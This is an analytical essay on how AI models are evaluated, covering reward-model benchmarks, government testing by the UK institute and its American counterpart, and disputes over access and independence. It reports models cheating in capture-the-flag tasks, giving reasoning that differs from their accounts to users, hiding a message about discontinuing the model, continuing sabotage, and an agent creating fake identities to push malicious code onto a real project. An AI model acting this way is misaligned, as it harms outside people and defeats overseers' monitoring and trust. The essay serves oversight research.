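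The reward models also matched human rankings less closely among bad answers than among good ones. The correlation with the human order was 0.19 for the hundred items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the hundred they ranked lowest, which means that about 54% of pairs in the lowest hundred were in the same order. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models are more sensitive at the top of the range because labellers are usually asked to pick the better answer, not the worse one.

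This could matter a good deal for safety training. If a policy nearly always complies with a dangerous request, almost all its sampled answers will be harmful, and the reward model has to distinguish slightly harmful answers from very harmful ones to move the policy toward safer answers. RewardBench 2's items don't test this, because a reward model is marked correct if it scores the refusal highest, however it orders the three harmful answers.

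A 2026 follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined where such preferences come from. It used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships). Across 27 positively worded prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based reward model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based one.

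The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models underneath. Comparing the logarithms of two models' probabilities for each word would give too much weight to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted the difference by how likely the word was:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as its answer and q is the probability that Llama does. If p is 10% and q is 60%, the score is their average, 0.35, times the difference in their logarithms, 1.79, which is 0.63. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, the difference in logarithms is larger, 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000003. By this measure, "Freedom" most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma one, and "Love" was almost at the opposite end. "Freedom" scored above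 "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models. The split between agency and communion words was also present before either model was trained to follow instructions.

Training on preference labels reduced the difference that reward models inherited from their base models, but didn't reliably remove it. The researchers trained pairs of reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 labels, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With labels from another source, the two models came close together after about 100,000. A reward model trained from Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 labels. A pair of reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 labels, though their training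 method also preserved more of the base model.

A preference for freedom over love is not a safety failure, but it matters because two reward models with similar safety scores can still encourage different answers when someone asks for advice about, for example, leaving a family business. The researchers infer this from the words the reward models score highest and did not train policies to confirm it. They cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who followed language models through RLHF and found that differences between base models narrowed but persisted. This result makes the inference more plausible but doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution.

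Both audits list only university affiliations, mostly at Oxford, so neither is an official government study. One of their authors, Christopher Summerfield, also worked on UK AISI's persuasion study.

### What the builders claim

Malik and colleagues could fairly reply that much of this criticism faults their safety items for not doing something they were never designed to do. They left out four of CoCoNot's categories because developers still disagree about how a model should respond to them: subjective matters, unclear requests, requests that need an ability the model lacks, and requests that treat the model as a person. They checked every remaining item by hand. They wanted a benchmark with defensible right answers, and broadening it would have meant taking sides on disputed questions. An evaluator who included the restaurant plan, for instance, would have to decide how much discouragement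 a good answer should contain.

This is a good defence of the test items, but it doesn't justify the name "Safety". Readers who see a Safety score of 96.9 probably won't realise that it leaves out sycophancy, needless refusals and most disputed requests. A name like "preference for refusing harmful requests" would describe the evidence better. Many tests of finished models have the same problem of construct validity.

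The builders also say that accuracy on benchmarks like theirs is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. Their PPO results support this for accuracy in general, since reward models with very low scores trained poor policies. For safety, the claim is plausible but untested. A reward model that prefers the tattoo guides to the refusal will push a policy towards writing such guides if training includes such requests. But a developer may leave those requests out or use a separate reward signal for them, in which case a reward model with a poor safety score might do little damage.

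Comparing reward models 6 and 9 would be a useful first test, because they share a base model and labels but are 17 points apart on Safety. If the policy trained with model 9 complied with many more harmful requests than the one trained with model 6, that would support the builders' claim. If the two policies behaved alike, a developer would have little reason to reject a reward model for a low safety score alone.

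## Does behaviour in a government test match behaviour in use?

A government institute can give a finished model a task and record what it does, rather than infer its behaviour from a reward model's scores. But like benchmark scores, the results may not predict how the model will behave when customers use it. Most of the evidence on this is indirect, and concerns how tests differ from ordinary use and how much those differences change a model's behaviour.

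### Cheating

In AISI's cyber tasks, a model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system, under rules that limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as breaking a rule or leaving the task's scope to reach the flag by a shortcut. Unprompted, some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the software that ran the test.

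All five models tried to cheat in some runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate was 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. If those 475 runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would run from about 11% to 18%, so the order of OpenAI's three models may be due to chance. AISI saw no clear trend between ability and cheating, and suspects that each developer's training methods matter more.

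AISI found these attempts with a monitor, another language model that reads the full record of a run and marks any cheating. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it misses. The reported rate depends on both kinds of error:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of runs with cheating, s is the share of those runs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. If the monitor caught 80% of cheating and raised no false alarms, a reported 14.1% would mean a true rate of 17.6%. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating, but they are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. If the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the true rate would be about 12%, lower than the reported one. AISI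 doesn't give either error rate in its post.

The rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. A successful cheat that nobody notices inflates a capability score. Suppose that in 475 runs a model finds the flag honestly 190 times and cheats in another 67. The model's measured success rate is 54% if every cheat works and the evaluator misses them all, 40% if the evaluator counts them as failures, and 47% if the evaluator leaves those runs out. None of these is clearly the right figure for ability, because the model might have solved some of the 67 if it had kept to the rules.

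AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a capability result. They know of no cheating that this check has missed, but they can't rule out cheating that they failed to recognise. Cheating badly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

AISI found that asking models afterwards whether they had broken any rules was unreliable. They didn't consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. The reasoning that models write while they work is also incomplete. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much it writes before each action, left no reasoning at all in 87% of its cases. These gaps further weaken AISI's earlier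 search for sandbagging, which relied on what models wrote.

Cheating in a test is also evidence about conduct in use, because an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may take them when working for a customer. AISI is most concerned about work where it is hard to check whether the agent succeeded. Cheating rates probably don't carry over to office work, since a hacking task encourages a model to look for unexpected ways in. Impossible tasks may also increase cheating. AISI once misconfigured a task so that it had no honest solution, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems.

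### Recognising a test

Cheating can make a model look more able than it is, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make it look better behaved. Evaluators measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They read a model's reasoning and count how often it mentions, unprompted, that the situation looks like a test, or they show the model a mixture of records from tests and real use and ask it which are which. A model that labels 90% of the test records and 20% of the real ones as tests can distinguish them fairly well, but labelling half of each as tests shows no ability to tell them apart.

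Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. Asking the model whether it is being tested shows what it can recognise when prompted, which may be more than it recognises unprompted during a task.

In November 2025, AISI tested three Anthropic models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 was slightly less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to remark on being tested, but both could distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. In April 2026, AISI tested four models with an expanded set of scenarios, and all four could reliably do the same.

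Developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for written reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of its alignment tests' limits, adding that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, described Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated and raised the concern that it had behaved well to pass the tests.

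A test environment can contain many clues about who is running the test. In another experiment from April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

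The effect of awareness on a result depends on how often it occurs. Let t be the rate of bad behaviour in the test, a the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and u the rate in the remaining runs, which are the best guide to ordinary use. Then:

(t − a) / (1 − a) ≤ u ≤ t / (1 − a)

If the calculated lower limit is negative, zero replaces it. The true value of u is near the top of the range if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and near the bottom if it misbehaves when it suspects a test because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

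The top of the range matters for AISI's work on sabotage. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) tested four Anthropic models as research agents in 297 simulated scenarios, some involving research that threatened the model's continued operation. It found no unprompted sabotage. But if each scenario counted as one independent run, a model that sabotaged 1% of runs would still complete all 297 without sabotage about 5% of the time. If that model suspected a test in 80% of runs and sabotaged only in the rest, its rate in the rest would be 5%.

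Refusals also make a clean result less informative, because a model that declines a task cannot sabotage it. In the November 2025 tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. The two newest models in the April tests, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, so their clean results are more informative.

In a second test, AISI had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt and gave it to the tested model as its own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning differed from its account to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A real agent could inherit another model's sabotage if several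 models shared a project, but AISI treats this test as less direct evidence than the unprompted one. The result shows that a model with no recorded sabotage of its own may still fail to stop sabotage already under way.

### Changing the setting

A model's rate of bad behaviour also depends on details of the test unrelated to whether the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), who are mostly AISI researchers, therefore measured how the rate changes when they alter the setting. They collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In one environment, the model chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. Hiding that message counts as unsanctioned behaviour.

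The researchers varied 12 features of each environment independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they would matter to a model pursuing a goal of its own, such as a threat to replace it or a hint that people would review its actions. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of. A logistic regression then estimated the effect of each feature:

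odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b represents the model and the environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. Because the effects add inside the exponential, they multiply the odds. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, giving the model an explicit goal and implying that people had different aims each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. By this formula, a 2% rate would rise to about 3% with one of these features and 4.4% with both.

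Strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour overall, and for 30% to 70% in individual models. AISI takes this as some evidence that earlier, one-off cases of misbehaviour partly reflected real misalignment, a tendency to act against what people intend. But the split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose, and the study can't show why a goal conflict affects behaviour. Instructions also mattered a good deal, so a company that tells its agent to act independently may see different behaviour from one that tells it to consult people when unsure.

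These results are a reason to distrust any rate measured in a single environment. The absolute rates in the study are an especially poor guide to ordinary use, because the first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to change them until some appeared.

This search can create false findings. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The threat may have been irrelevant, because the researcher selected the version that happened to produce the most misbehaviour, and almost any change to it would be likely to reduce misbehaviour. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

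### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, agents in an AISI test acted against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

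In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

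Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 come to 21%, a poor estimate of the general rate. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left public instructions and account details that later agents found and used. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But other agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

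According to OpenAI, the instructions also didn't cover how the agents could use the open internet, although they named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI's April study suggests that an explicit instruction to avoid actions people would disapprove of might have helped.

A customer would be unlikely to reproduce these conditions, because the tested versions of the models weren't commercially available. AISI had also seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But ordinary work with agents also involves internet access and difficult tasks, so a customer's agent could face some of the same pressures even with its filters on.

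It is unclear whether the Mythos 5 agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub was probably the real site. It still appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

### Simulating the same kind of attack

AISI then built a simulation of this kind of situation, with no connection to the real internet, and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before release. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task, and the model then proposed an attack on targets outside the test. In some runs it then wrote malicious code, invented contributors and posted comments supporting its own work until a simulated reviewer approved the code.

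Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's odds of completing an attack were about six times Sol's, a much larger difference than the factor of 1.5 for a goal conflict in AISI's study of environments. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

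AISI measured the 29.2% with the cyber classifiers switched off, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The simulation also started from a situation that had led to trouble before, which few customers' tasks would resemble. The result shows that the underlying model would take these steps under those conditions, so OpenAI relies partly on the filters to prevent them. It does not estimate how often the released product attacks anyone. Filters for hacking may do little about an agent that exceeds its authority in other ways, such as approving its own expenses.

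OpenAI says its safeguards for a model as capable as Astra must cover both attackers who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests covers only the first danger. In AISI's simulation nobody asked for an attack, so the model had no such request to refuse.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, with Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Socket, a software-security company, objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that make Astra look less well behaved, although the system card describes them. Both sets of results could be correct, since a model can be more careful in familiar situations than in unusual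 ones. A buyer who saw only one set could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

Help Net Security reports that, in the simulation, Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automatic. This part of the simulation seems closer to ordinary use, because a company that leaves an agent to work overnight could easily set up a similar reply.

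AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation. If it suspected a simulation in half of the runs, its attack rate in the other half could be anywhere from zero to 58%, based on the limits given earlier. If it suspected one in only a tenth of runs, the rate in the rest would be between 21% and 32%.

AISI's later investigation of Mythos 5 gives a reason not to dismiss such attacks as play-acting. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when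 the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. This advice is sound, because in July a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that real people were simulated.

In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the July transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A replay measures how likely a model is to attack once it has reached that point, so the 83% gives little indication of how often Mythos 5 would get there.

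XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Customers should see at least part of the improvement in ordinary use if it came from training, but it may disappear there if it came from awareness of being evaluated.

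### Realism and containment

The July incident would not have happened on a closed network. But human attackers can download tools and look things up, so a test without the internet may understate what a model could do for them. A model can also recognise from the missing connection that the setting is artificial. Open access, however, allows a model to harm strangers and makes cheating easier, since some models search the internet for solutions. Restricting access can therefore make the test safer and the capability score more accurate.

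AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute has made the three changes it promised and can resume most of its testing. It has tightened control of internet access, which evaluators must now justify. It monitors runs as they happen to try to block out-of-scope actions before they do damage. It has also reconsidered how it designs tests, including how to check that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

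These changes rest on a principle that AISI (2026) stated later that month: a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The July set-up did not meet this standard because its safety depended partly on the agents choosing not to misuse the internet. AISI admits that it accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

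A test announced in December 2026 shows that a contained environment can still produce clear results about ability. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no planted route to the end, and ran every test with the internet off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 76%, using the same 95% interval as before.

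The result is weaker evidence about real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that no security team was responding to the attack and that the network had no cloud services or real users. A router error also let the models reach protected systems from the start. This was at least the third set-up error that AISI reported in 2026, after the impossible task and the faulty instructions in July, so the environment needs as much checking as the transcripts.

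It is probably harder to test a model's conduct in a contained environment than to test its abilities. A model can show that it is able to break into a server even if it doesn't believe anyone owns the server. But to find out whether it would deceive a stranger, evaluators need it to believe the stranger is real, and they can't ethically use a real stranger without consent.

### Reading transcripts, improving tests and monitoring use

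Defenders of government testing can reply that evaluators found most of these problems themselves, largely by reading transcripts. After the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts from past tests, according to iTnews. It has also released open-source tools, including Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it. Transcript review is good at detecting cheating, because the transcript usually shows the forbidden action even if the model wrote no reasoning about it. It is less effective at detecting evaluation awareness, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may leave nothing unusual to find.

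Evaluators can make it harder for models to notice that they are being tested by removing names and other clues, and by starting from records of real work instead of invented scenarios. They can then ask models to tell test records from real ones, and a test passes if models do no better than chance. AISI's sabotage scenarios failed this check in April 2026. Testing the same model with its safeguards on and off would also show how much its behaviour depends on them.

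Some behaviour is too rare for any practical test before release to catch reliably. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A product that carries out a million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Monitoring after release can find these cases, but only after the agent has acted. OpenAI says that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their written reasoning.

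The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, used AISI funding to study more than 18,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports that the study found nearly 700 incidents in which AI systems acted against users' intentions or deceived someone, and that the number of credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. Some of the behaviour had previously appeared only in experiments, so this is good evidence that it also happens outside tests.

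The 700 incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs in use. They make up about 4% of the transcripts, but people are much more likely to post a conversation in which something went wrong, and the rise could partly reflect more people using agents. For a fair comparison, a developer would need to run the same monitor over the test transcripts and a random sample of customers' sessions with the same model.

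## Who should run the tests, and what must they be allowed to see?

Only the developer has its customers' sessions, so outsiders would have to trust it to make that comparison honestly. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, discussed this kind of problem in *Evaluations*, the March 2024 essay in his newsletter Interconnects that announced the benchmark. He argued that evaluators now needed trust as well as "performance", by which he meant roughly technical strength. He thought few organisations had both, because companies were losing trust as they tried to make money from AI, while bodies such as NIST had "an abundance of trust and little to offer on performance". He saw testing as a natural role for government. Lambert had an interest in the argument, since he also wrote that his employer, Ai2, could offer both trust and performance.

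Evaluation was also becoming more expensive. One run of AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers, cost between $5 and $15, and Ai2 couldn't afford human testing for every model. Hidden test sets, which developers can't train on, are expensive too, because whoever holds them has to maintain them and test every model on them. Lambert suggested that governments might pay, since they are good at spending money for the sake of trust.

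The argument about price has held up well. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure a hardened network called Zero Energy, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the test. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, the model used only about $50 worth of tokens, and AISI had expected the test to last for months. Running a test can be cheap even when building one that stays difficult takes a specialist team.

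Government funding for this work varies widely. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the UK promised AISI an extra £120 million in October 2026. The American centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), gets $10 million a year. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, reports that this is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

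### Access by agreement

A well-funded institute may still have no models to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill.

In September 2026 that goodwill looked uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although American testers had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

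On 24 September, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable if a new model can find flaws in software the government uses, because everyone who gets the model early adds some risk until engineers have fixed those flaws. But the request also means that AISI's access depends on the American government as well as on the companies.

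The interruption seems to have been short. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the actual interruption may have been shorter or longer. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

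Later that month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that he didn't name them all, so it is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has said that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, so at least one of the two companies had resumed sharing new models by then.

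An institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to soften its report on the last one. AISI's recent publications don't suggest that it has done this, since it reported Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks and Mythos 5's attack on a real project. Developers can also choose which models AISI sees, which is a bigger weakness. If a model has no AISI result, the public can't tell whether the developer feared the test, the American government objected or AISI was busy.

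A House of Commons committee wants access to have a basis in law. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises its proposal for a bill and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The separation may help AISI, because developers are likely to be more open with researchers than with officials who can stop a launch. But developers may be less open if they know that AISI's findings go straight to the regulator.

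A British law would have limits too. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the developer might launch at home first, and the American government could still ask it to delay sharing the model. Narayan conceded that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In December 2026 the British government was still relying on persuasion. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

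### The American centre and the White House

The American centre has struggled with independence. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

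Senator Ted Budd argues against the pause in the *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He welcomes the security agencies' expertise but asks the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe models. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

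The centre and AISI still published their Kimi K3 assessment in late July, during the pause. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so officials may have treated foreign models differently. There are good reasons to classify the details of a working attack, but classifying scores is much harder to defend, because customers can't use them and other evaluators can't check them.

The centre has also lost much of its distance from the White House. Its director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA reported in October that three senior officials were also due to move to the White House, and a White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Critics fear that politicians could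 alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect closer ties to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre isn't publishing, so outsiders can't easily find out who is right.

Lambert had expected NIST to bring trust but little technical strength. By 2026, NIST's AI centre had built difficult tests of its own, but people were questioning its independence.

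### The evaluations of DeepSeek

Some of that distrust goes back to the centre's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, of September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some private. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from a user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

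The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models and to assess "malign foreign influence", so the administration decided whose models the centre examined and some of what it looked for.

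In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece. He has a stake in the matter because he makes uncensored models, including the Dolphin family that supplied some of RewardBench 2's unsafe answers, but several of his objections are fair. The evaluators looked for Chinese political bias but not American political bias. Outsiders cannot repeat the private benchmarks. Sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China carries a risk that running the weights on one's own computer does not, and a warning about "DeepSeek" can easily obscure this difference.

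Other parts of his case are weaker. He complains that the evaluators didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the American models, gpt-oss, has open weights. He also argues at length that DeepSeek's weights contain no spyware, but NIST doesn't list spyware among its findings. Lutnick's language doesn't make the measurements wrong either. The choice of jailbreak could matter more, because a widely known technique favours developers who have already defended against it.

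The centre's next major report on the company is easier to defend. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, puts that model about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluators committed to their benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of its published scores to rule out a configuration error. They also found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 report had found an American model cheaper, so the centre was evidently willing to publish a result that favoured a Chinese company.

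Brand and Lambert (2026) criticise the method in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, arguing that three of the nine benchmarks explain the large gap in the overall score. The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6. According to NIST, the two models perform about the same on DeepSeek's own figures. The centre gives equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain.

| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
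|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Maths | 6.7% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 6.7% | 95% | 96% |
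| SMT 2025 | Maths | 6.7% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks and leads by an average of 0.7 points on the other six. A plain average of all nine puts V4 Pro 4.8 points behind. Weighting by domain gives the first three benchmarks half of the total weight and widens the gap to 7.7 points. The centre's statistical model, which also accounts for the difficulty of each task, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and V4 Pro 800. That difference means Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

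Brand and Lambert are right that a few benchmarks decide the result, but this doesn't make the result wrong. Both models score above 90% on all the maths benchmarks, which leaves little room for a difference to show. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are also the two tests the centre describes as held out, meaning developers shouldn't have been able to train on them. A model tuned to public benchmarks would do worse on held-out ones, but so would one that was weak at abstract reasoning and at moving software between programming languages. The cyber score is the least certain of the three because the evaluators ran only part of that benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest.

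PortBench is close to what Lambert asked for in 2024, a hidden test set that a government maintains. Because the tasks are hidden, developers can't easily train for them, but outsiders have to take the centre's word that they are sound until it publishes the detailed description it has promised.

Brand and Lambert also object to the scaffold. The evaluators gave every model the same simple software and token budget so that the scores would be comparable. But developers train many coding models to work inside a particular tool, such as Claude Code, and the models may do better there. An identical scaffold is fairer for ranking, while the best scaffold available for each model is better for finding out what an attacker could do. The two critics disagree about how far ahead closed models are, with Lambert believing the lead is larger.

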